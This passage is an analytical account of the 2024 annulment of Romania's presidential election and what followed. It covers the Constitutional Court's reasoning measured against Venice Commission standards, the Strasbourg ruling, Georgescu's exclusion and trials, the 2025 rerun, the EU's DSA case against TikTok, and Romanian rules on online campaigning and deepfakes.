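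It is debatable how new the evidence was. Bianca Selejan-Gutan, a constitutional lawyer, noted in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) that the Court could have asked for the defence council's classified material before it confirmed the result on 2 December, but did not. The Polish think tank OSW (2024) reported that commentators disputed the annulment's legality because it reversed that confirmation.

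The Court has an arguable claim to the power to annul an election on its own motion, since Article 146(f) is broad and doesn't rule it out. But the Commission wanted any such power to be limited to exceptional circumstances and "clearly regulated", and a general duty to watch over the procedure doesn't meet that standard.

### The notes as proof

Normally, whoever asks for an annulment has to prove that it is justified. The Commission wrote that when a court starts the case itself, it has to explain in its reasoning what evidence it relies on and why it is convinced that the irregularities may have affected the outcome.

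The judges wrote that they had "taken note" of the declassified notes and immediately concluded that irregularities had tainted the election throughout. The only other evidence they cited about the campaign was Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing on it. They mentioned no TikTok data, witnesses or submissions from candidates.

The Commission said that courts must not base such decisions solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders could not verify them. Iohannis had declassified the notes two days before the ruling, so the Court can claim to have followed the letter of this standard. It is harder to argue that the Court fulfilled its purpose, because the public could read the services' conclusions, for instance about the 25,000 accounts, but not the records behind them.

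Some of the evidence was good, especially on Peșchir's payments. The judges had very little time, but that doesn't fully explain why they heard nobody, since Georgescu and Lasconi could have sent in written comments within a day. The Commission allows courts to shorten procedures in election disputes, but it insists on "some form of hearing or consultation with the affected parties", even when a court acts on its own initiative. It added that these safeguards matter more when a court has wider discretion, and the Court had just interpreted its own discretion very broadly.

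### An unfree vote and an unequal contest

The judges reasoned that voters are free only if they can form an opinion from correct information, without undue influence. They found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and exploited platforms' algorithms, and that the campaign material lacked the required labels. They also found the contest unequal, because this candidate's online exposure had reduced that of the other candidates "in direct proportion". They held that the candidate had broken campaign finance rules, since his declared spending of zero lei was incompatible with both the notes and common sense.

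The points about money and labels are the strongest. The Commission wrote that the ordinary rules on campaign finance and transparency also apply online, and that a judge should ask whether someone broke them and whether the breach was serious enough to have influenced the result. The Court's reasoning still has a gap, because Peșchir's payments don't automatically count as Georgescu's spending and the judges didn't show that Georgescu knew of or agreed to them. Snoop also later reported that part of the promotion described in the notes was a PNL campaign.

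The argument about exposure is weaker. The judges gave no figures for any candidate, and "in direct proportion" is a guess about how feeds work. A Georgescu video might have replaced a Ciolacu video, but it might just as well have replaced one unrelated to the election. The Commission warned that a candidate's success on social media doesn't by itself show that they broke any rule.

It was also sceptical about annulling elections because of what candidates say, since political messages usually fall under freedom of expression. The judges wrote that the campaign had disinformed voters, but they identified no false statement.

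The references to artificial intelligence are even vaguer. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), a summary for a European legal bulletin, reports a finding of "improper use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence". The judges' own wording is more evasive. They attributed to the notes a claim that someone had used AI without transparency and in breach of electoral law, and they set a general rule that candidates, parties and supporters must be open about using AI. But when describing this candidate's conduct, they wrote only that he had "manipulated digital technologies".

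In Ruling 32, the Constitutional Court did not specify which use of AI it meant, and it may have meant only TikTok's recommender system. The declassified intelligence notes had identified no AI-generated material in Georgescu's campaign, so the ruling is not evidence that there was any.

The Commission's central criterion was whether any of this changed the result. It thought that requiring proof of an actual effect would set too high a hurdle, so it asked for irregularities serious enough to raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. But it listed Romania among the countries whose law appears to demand more, namely that an effect on the result was more likely than not.

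The judges wrote that preferential treatment had distorted the will of the voters, but they didn't discuss whether the ranking would otherwise have been different. They could have made a decent argument that it might have been. Ciolacu missed the run-off by so few votes that if the manipulation cost him slightly more votes than it cost Lasconi, it put the wrong person in the run-off, even if the manipulation didn't account for Georgescu's whole lead. This argument would have fitted Article 52, which covers the ranking of candidates for the second round. But in a race this close, almost any irregularity could have had the same effect, so the argument would justify annulling a great many elections.

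### Annulling everything

According to the Commission, courts should annul elections only as a last resort, and only in the areas where the irregularities mattered. The Court was justified in annulling the whole election, because an online campaign reaches the whole country and annulling the results of a few districts would have been pointless.

The court could instead have let the run-off go ahead and examined the complaints afterwards, as it had announced on 5 December. Prosecutors and the electoral authority could have investigated the campaign's funding in the meantime. The judges wrote that such practices entitle the competent authorities to investigate and impose sanctions, but they didn't explain why this would not have been enough.

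The best reply is that waiting could have made things worse. If Georgescu had won on 8 December, the Court would have had to choose between confirming a president whose campaign it considered unlawful and removing one whom a majority had just elected. The Commission's test is whether annulment does less harm than accepting a flawed result. The Commission also suggested that courts may consider state sovereignty when they cannot know the effects of an attack from outside. Reasonable people could disagree about which option would have done less harm, but the judges didn't compare them, at least not in writing.

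Annulments of presidential elections are rare in Europe but not new. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled a run-off in 2004 because of widespread fraud. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled one in 2016 over the handling of postal votes and the early release of results, without evidence of intentional fraud. Both cases concerned voting or counting, whereas the Romanian judges annulled an election over the campaign, whose effect on votes is much harder to measure. The Commission wanted states to write rules for such emergencies and gave Norway as an example. Since 2022, Norway's parliament has been able to order a new election by a two-thirds majority if an extraordinary event, such as a cyberattack, prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting.

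Legal scholars have not settled on a view of the ruling. The subtitle of *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) places it between constitutional guardianship and judicial overreach. In *Autoritarism*, Iancu discusses it in connection with "militant democracy", the idea that a democracy may restrict the rights of those who would abolish it. Iancu also identifies a "liberal-constitutional" form of authoritarianism.

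### What Strasbourg decided

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024. The court first refused his urgent request for provisional measures, as The Brussels Times reported in *ECHR rejects appeal against Romanian presidential election annulment*. A committee of three judges then unanimously declared the whole application inadmissible in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

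The judges rejected Georgescu's case mainly because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free elections only to "the legislature". They found that Romania's presidency was not part of the legislature, because the president cannot propose laws and can send a law back to parliament only once. The right to a fair trial did not apply either, because it covers civil rights and criminal charges, whereas standing for president is a political right. Georgescu also invoked freedom of expression and association but offered no arguments on them.

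The judges therefore did not consider whether the annulment was justified. Many people thought the Court had endorsed the annulment or annulled the election itself, so it published a *Q&A* (2025) explaining that it "did not judge the fairness of the election or the annulment decision".

### Barred from the rerun

Georgescu planned to run again. In late February 2025, prosecutors questioned him and opened a criminal case. The accusations included campaign funding fraud and acts against the constitutional order, according to JURIST's *Romania prosecutors launch criminal case against former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu* (2025). Georgescu replied on Facebook that they were inventing evidence "to justify stealing the election", DW reported.

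On 9 March the Central Electoral Bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy, and two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the rejection. The bureau relied on two of the Court's earlier decisions, one of which was Ruling 32. It considered it inadmissible for the person whose conduct had led to the annulment to qualify for the rerun.

The other decision concerned Diana Șoșoacă, a nationalist politician whom the Court had removed from the ballot in October 2024. The Court held that her statements against Romania's membership of NATO and the EU, and against the constitution's democratic principles, were incompatible with the office. Until then, candidates had needed to meet only formal conditions. One judge dissented because no legal provision allowed the Court to add conditions "of an obviously subjective nature". Selejan-Gutan argued in December that this broad reading of the Court's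 powers had also made the annulment possible, and expected it to keep other candidates off the ballot, which happened three months later.

Everyone could check what Șoșoacă had said, and the dispute over her exclusion was about whether it should matter. The case against Georgescu, by contrast, depended on facts in the notes, which the Court had accepted without hearing him and the bureau then treated as established. No trial had tested those facts, and no criminal court had convicted him of anything. His exclusion also made Romania stricter than most member states. In January the Venice Commission had recalled its 2009 survey, in which most did not bar a candidate from a repeat election for having caused the annulment, although it noted that a criminal conviction may make someone ineligible.

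### A judge in Ploiești, and the vote

Ten days before the rerun, a single judge nearly disrupted it. A voter from the town of Pucioasa had sued the Constitutional Court on 10 April, paying 70 lei (about €14) in court fees. She argued that Ruling 32 was an ordinary administrative act because the judges had not followed court procedure: they had met in private, summoned nobody and heard no arguments. She also argued that a "generally binding" ruling is not necessarily final.

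The prosecutor objected that no ordinary court could review such a ruling. In the Ploiești Court of Appeal's *Sentinţa nr. 135* (2025), the judge dismissed the objection, reasoning that the Constitutional Court is a central public authority and that the appeal court reviews such authorities' administrative acts. He found in the voter's favour and suspended the annulment. The High Court of Cassation and Justice overturned the judgment the next day. The complaint about the missing hearing was serious, but no election result would be safe if any regional court could suspend the Constitutional Court's decisions on elections.

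By then Ilie Bolojan, the president of the Senate, was interim president. Ruling 32 had kept Iohannis in office past the end of his term on 21 December, but he resigned in February 2025. Simion ran with Georgescu's support, while Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, ran as a pro-European independent. Crin Antonescu was the governing coalition's candidate.

| Candidate | First round, 4 May 2025 | Run-off, 18 May 2025 |
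|---|---|---|
| George Simion | 40.96% | 46.40% |
| Nicușor Dan | 20.99% | 53.60% |
| Crin Antonescu | 20.07% | – |

Lasconi, who had been two days from a run-off in December, received less than 3%. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul this election as well, and the judges unanimously refused.

In November 2024 Georgescu and Simion together received almost 37% of the vote. Six months later, Simion alone got 41% in the first round of the rerun. This lasting support makes it less likely that hidden promotion on TikTok had produced most of Georgescu's vote. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because anger about the annulment probably won Simion some votes, and people who discovered Georgescu through a manipulated campaign may have stayed loyal.

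### The criminal cases

Georgescu is on trial in two cases with a political background. In the first, prosecutors accuse him of complicity in an attempted coup after the annulment. They charge the main defendant, the mercenary Horațiu Potra, with attempted actions against the constitutional order, weapons and explosives offences, and public incitement. Potra came back from Dubai in custody in November 2025. Judges moved him to house arrest in June 2026 and released him under judicial supervision in September, according to *Romanian court lifts house arrest for mercenary Horațiu Potra* (2026).

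The prosecution had a setback in March 2026, when the Bucharest Court of Appeal excluded dozens of witness statements and related material, as Brussels Signal's *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu ‘obtained unlawfully’* (2026) reported. But on 2 April the same court announced that the trial could begin, according to Dumitrescu's *Court rules to continue coup d’état trial of far-right Romanian politician*.

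The other trial is about fascist propaganda. Prosecutors say that between 2020 and 2025 Georgescu repeatedly praised Romania's wartime dictator, Ion Antonescu, and the Iron Guard, a fascist movement, and that he gave the movement's salute at a protest in 2021. A court lifted his judicial supervision in this case in April 2026, as Romania Insider's *Romania’s former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu released from judicial supervision* reported.

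As Reuters describes the charges, neither trial is about who paid for the TikTok campaign. The trials therefore won't test the Court's finding that Georgescu broke campaign finance rules, even if judges convict him in both.

In a third case, unrelated to the election, prosecutors accuse Georgescu of orchestrating a €1.1 million fraud. In November 2026 they indicted him and Ionel Rusen for fraud and for forming an organised criminal group. Georgescu had been in custody since 29 September. In October the appeal court kept him there after its two judges disagreed and a third joined them, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Călin Georgescu rămâne în arest preventiv* (2026). According to Popa's *Curtea de Apel a respins contestația DIICOT* (2026), a Bucharest judge moved him to house arrest on 9 November, finding no evidence that the money had reached him.

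That order became final on 23 November, and Georgescu went home with an electronic tag after 55 days in custody. A tribunal in neighbouring Ilfov county had issued a separate house arrest order on 18 November. Both sides appealed, the prosecutors to return him to custody and Georgescu to get a milder measure. The appeal court was due to rule on 25 November, according to Pușcaș (2026), in *Călin Georgescu s-ar putea întoarce după gratii*.

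Georgescu denies wrongdoing in all three cases and calls the fraud case "politically fabricated", according to The Straits Times' *Former Romanian presidency frontrunner given house arrest pending trial* (2026). The fraud trial has no date yet because a judge must first review the indictment and evidence and decide whether the case can go to trial.

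## The EU case against TikTok and Romania's rules on online campaigning and deepfakes

The European Commission is examining TikTok's conduct in a case it opened eleven days after the annulment. The case is separate from the trials in Romania, which concern Georgescu and his associates. The Commission itself enforces the strictest parts of the DSA, which apply to "very large" platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok reports 135.9 million such users.

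### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large platform to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from its design or use, including harm to elections and civic discourse. The platform must examine its recommender system, moderation, advertising and terms of use, and how someone could exploit them with fake accounts or automation. It must also account for regional and linguistic differences. In Romania that could mean employing enough moderators who read Romanian, and knowing that election posts must carry the financial agent's code. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks.

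Whether TikTok breached the DSA depends on the precautions it took. It could be in breach even if Georgescu would have won the first round without it, and it would owe no fine if it had taken every reasonable precaution but still hosted a campaign that changed the result.

The Constitutional Court had considered whether the vote was free and the contest equal, so the outcome of the EU case against TikTok wouldn't show whether the annulment was right. The Commission kept the two issues separate from the start. Its *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections* (2024), published the day before the annulment, called the electoral process a matter for the Romanian authorities "and ultimately the Romanian people".

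It is unclear how carefully a platform must manage election risks to comply with EU law. TikTok put election misinformation in its top tier of priorities in its risk report for 2023. But KPMG, which audited the 2024 assessment, said it had too little information to form an opinion on how TikTok managed these risks. According to the DSA Observatory, KPMG wanted to know which criteria the Commission was applying in its existing proceedings against the company. In its election guidelines, the Commission tells platforms to learn the national campaign rules and work closely with national authorities, but it doesn't specify when carelessness becomes unlawful.

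### From questions to a fine

The Commission starts a case by requesting information. On 2 October 2024, almost two months before the first round, it asked TikTok about its recommender system and elections, so Georgescu's success can't have been the reason. On 29 November, it asked how TikTok had analysed and reduced the risk of inauthentic or automated use. It sent an urgent third request after the intelligence notes were declassified, according to the European Commission's *Ad hoc Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024).

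On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve evidence, including internal documents on how its recommender system works and how it deals with coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The order also covers any systematic breach of TikTok's ban on promoting political content through its monetisation features. Peșchir's payments would fall under this part of the order if he made them as livestream gifts. The order applies to national elections between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. Euronews (2024) named those in Romania, Croatia, Austria, Greece and Germany. The period ended before the Romanian rerun in May 2025.

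The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December over the risk that people manipulate its recommender system and over its policies on political advertising and paid political content. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists the declassified notes among the grounds, along with third-party reports, TikTok's risk assessments and internal company documents. The investigators therefore had more material than the Constitutional Court did.

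The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "serious indications that foreign actors interfered" through TikTok. The Commission doesn't have to prove foreign interference to win the case. A purely Romanian scheme to buy influence would also be a risk to elections, and TikTok would have had the same duty to look for it.

In formal proceedings, the Commission can carry out inspections, request access to algorithms and impose interim measures. If it concludes that TikTok probably broke the law, it issues preliminary findings. TikTok can then read the file and reply, and the Commission consults the board of national regulators. According to European Interest's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act*, a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, a period of closer supervision and periodic penalties. TikTok can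 also offer commitments, which the Commission may accept instead.

The DSA sets no deadline for any of this. Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) reported on 8 October that, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, the Commission was asking TikTok for a considerable amount of evidence and every other election in Europe now contributed to the investigation. Costache (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, noted that Regnier gave no details of the checks under way. On 7 November, Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* described the outcome as still awaited.

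The European Commission's list of its DSA cases makes it possible to compare this pace with that of the cases that ended in fines:

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 |
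| TikTok (elections) | 17 December 2024 | None by early November 2026 | – |

In the other three cases, the Commission reached preliminary findings after about seven, fifteen and nine months. The election case had gone almost two years without any. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fine on X concerned matters such as misleading blue checkmarks, which are easier to prove than poor management of election risks. But the preliminary findings against Temu also concerned risk assessment, in that case for illegal products.

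The Commission can also act quickly. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because it suspected that TikTok had launched the app without first assessing the risks, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. TikTok's binding commitments ended the case in August. That case concerned a feature TikTok could simply withdraw, which would be harder to do with its recommender system.

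### Findings about other things

The Commission has issued several preliminary findings against TikTok since the Romanian election, including three in 2026, but they do not advance the election case. The February findings concerned addictive design, and the July findings concerned the protection of minors. MOZ's *Strafe droht* reported the July findings as another step in the Commission's campaign on child safety.

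The European Commission's preliminary findings in November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more videos on a subject, such as sadness or body image, the more someone watches them. The Commission objected to how TikTok had assessed and reduced the danger to mental health. A Romanian reader could mistake the headline for a finding about the election. The same mechanism could give a voter more and more Georgescu videos, so the investigators may have learned something useful for the election case, but they have made no finding about it.

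Two findings from 2025 are closer to the Romanian problem, although they come from an older case. In May the Commission criticised TikTok's public archive of advertisements, and in December it accepted the company's commitments to fix it. Such an archive helps researchers only if someone has declared the advertisement, and most of the FameUp influencers had not declared theirs. In October the Commission provisionally found that TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. This finding matters more for Romania, because outside researchers have struggled to establish what TikTok showed Romanian voters.

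### ANCOM, Dublin and Brussels

Three days after the first round, ANCOM's vice-president, Pavel Popescu, called for TikTok to be suspended in Romania from the next day until the authorities finished investigating. ANCOM had no power to suspend it. TikTok's European company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises it for most purposes, but only the Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35.

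Even the Irish regulator could not have blocked TikTok without a court order. The DSA allows the responsible regulator to ask a court for a temporary block as a last resort, when an infringement persists, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Undeclared campaign money doesn't meet that test. A block meant to protect the vote would also have cut millions of Romanians off from the platform a few days before a parliamentary election.

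National authorities can themselves order a platform to remove content that is illegal under national law, or to hand over information about specific accounts. The Central Electoral Bureau had tried to get Georgescu's unlabelled posts removed this way.

ANCOM could also have brought the platforms together earlier. In *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024*, Lupu (2026) compared Romania with other member states that held or requested roundtables with platforms before their 2024 elections. Slovakia had one on 26 February, Luxembourg asked for two, and Slovenia, Austria and Ireland each asked for one. Romania's took place on 29 November, after the broadcasting regulator, the National Audiovisual Council, complained to the Commission.

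ANCOM argued in its defence that the DSA neither obliges states to request such a meeting nor lays down a procedure for it. This is true, but the Commission's spokesperson told News.ro that national coordinators organise the roundtables at their own discretion, so ANCOM could have held one. In March 2025, before the rerun, it organised a roundtable and a stress test in which platforms tried out their preparations.

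It is hard to know whether an earlier meeting would have helped, and nobody has shown that the Slovak or Austrian meetings prevented anything. But at a meeting in October, TikTok could at least have learned about the financial agent's code before the campaign, instead of four days before the vote.

### Too slow, too secret or too powerful

On 26 November 2024, 21 Romanian civil society organisations published an open letter criticising TikTok, the Commission and ANCOM for failing to engage proactively or openly. They also condemned the Romanian authorities for haphazard attempts to restrict online speech in disregard of the DSA. The groups wanted both more enforcement and less improvised censorship, though many later accounts treat these as opposing demands.

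In January 2026 two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, called the Commission's reaction "unacceptably slow", Romania Insider reported. Von der Leyen had replied that the Commission was still collecting facts and reviewing evidence. She pointed out that it had monitored TikTok during the 2025 rerun and that the company had improved how it detected and labelled political accounts. Barna objected that the disinformation had already had its effect by then, and he wanted mechanisms that work during a campaign.

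Nathalie Loiseau, the French MEP who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, objected more to the secrecy. In September 2026 she urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). The headline quoted her as saying that the matter could not remain a discussion between platforms and bureaucrats.

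The Commission could be more open, even though TikTok has a right to answer accusations before a verdict is published and some of the evidence is confidential business information. The Commission's list links to the decisions that opened the proceedings against X, AliExpress and Temu, but as of July 2026 it linked only to a press release for TikTok's election case.

On the same day, 15 September, the Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions. Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026) describes the Democracy Shield as a package of measures the Commission presented in November 2025. Its main new body, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, began work in February 2026. The centre pools information from member states and EU institutions and develops early warnings of foreign interference. This could answer Barna's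 complaint about timing, but deciding how to respond to a warning in the last week of a campaign is much harder than sharing it.

On 23 November 2026, AUR presented its own report on the annulment and accused the European Commission and ANCOM of censoring online messages in the 2024 campaign. One of its deputies, Laura Gherasim, alleged that a European rapid-response mechanism had been used to block accounts and posts, according to Mediafax's *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România* (2026).

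On 5 December 2024, the Commission announced that the signatories of the Code of Practice on Disinformation, then a voluntary agreement, had activated their Rapid Response System for the Romanian elections. Fact-checkers and civil society groups use the system to alert platforms to urgent content that they consider a threat to the vote. The platform then decides, under its own rules, whether to act.

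An alert is therefore not an order to delete a post, and the system's existence neither proves nor disproves AUR's claim. Even without an order, a company that expects a large fine may find it safer to delete a lawful post than to defend it, especially when nobody has told it how much care is enough. Publishing the alerts with TikTok's response to each would settle much of the argument.

Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee had made a broader accusation in their February 2026 report, treating the DSA as a foreign threat to free speech, including Americans' speech. The Commission generally replies that it is neutral. Its spokesperson told News.ro that it does not intervene in national elections and seeks fair conditions for all candidates. Regnier said in October 2026 that the Commission did not care who won, as long as the result reflected the citizens' choice and not a technology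 executive's preferences. But he added that it would of course prefer a "European" party to win.

### Romania's rules for online campaigns

The DSA regulates the platform, but national law has to cover the people who post campaign material and pay for it. In January 2025, the Romanian government changed the national rules for the rerun by adopting Emergency Ordinance 1/2025. Such an ordinance can take effect at once, before parliament votes on it.

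The ordinance required online political advertising to carry a label and identify who was behind it. It also gave very large platforms five hours to remove unlawful material after an order from the Central Electoral Bureau. This is a large improvement on the almost thirty hours TikTok needed in November 2024, but it leaves platforms little time to notice a flawed order.

In the rerun, the main difficulty was deciding whom the rules covered, because a candidate's paid video and an ordinary person's opinion of the candidate can look identical on a phone, though only the first is political advertising. The bureau ordered the removal of some posts by private citizens, and civil society groups objected that it was treating ordinary political speech as unlabelled advertising. This problem was predictable because the hidden campaigns of 2024 had worked by making paid posts look like personal opinions,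 and any rule broad enough to cover such posts easily covers real opinions as well.

An EU regulation that has applied since October 2025 makes a better distinction between political advertising and personal opinion. It requires advertisements to carry a label with the sponsor's name and exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. A regulator who suspects an influencer of undisclosed advertising therefore has to look for evidence of payment, which takes longer than reading the post and may well take longer than the campaign.

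### What a deepfake law would reach

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI to make one has had to disclose that it is artificial. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Romania had no authority that could impose fines when the duty took effect. The act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which probably includes many of the supporters who make videos for a candidate.

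Romanian politicians had started work on their own law before the act existed. A bill the Senate passed in 2023 covered images, audio and video falsified without a person's consent to make that person appear to say or do something they never said or did. Under the bill's definition, such material was usually, but not necessarily, made with AI. Anyone distributing it would have had to add a warning that it contained "imaginary" situations, or pay a fine. The Chamber of Deputies had the final vote.

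The AI Act allows a clearly labelled parody in which an AI-generated Ciolacu sings about the budget. For evident satire, it requires only that the disclosure be made in a way that does not spoil the work. The Senate's text would also have allowed the parody, but with a much more intrusive warning. Without a label, the parody would have broken the Senate's rule even if nobody could have believed it, because the definition of a deepfake depended on consent, which politicians rarely give for parodies of themselves.

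The laws fit malicious fakes much better on paper. In November 2026 Veridica described deepfake clips that again falsely claimed a general mobilisation had begun in Romania. Both texts target unlabelled clips of this sort. But someone who wants to frighten people about a war won't add a label, and may be anonymous or abroad. In practice the platform has to find the clip, and the DSA already lists marking deepfakes among the measures a very large platform can take against systemic risks.

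Suppose an influencer takes an undisclosed €1,000 to share a video of Georgescu speaking. If the video is genuine, neither definition applies. The wrongdoing is the hidden payment, which only the rules on campaign finance and political advertising cover. Most of the conduct described in the declassified notes was of this kind, so a deepfake law would have made very little difference to Georgescu's campaign.
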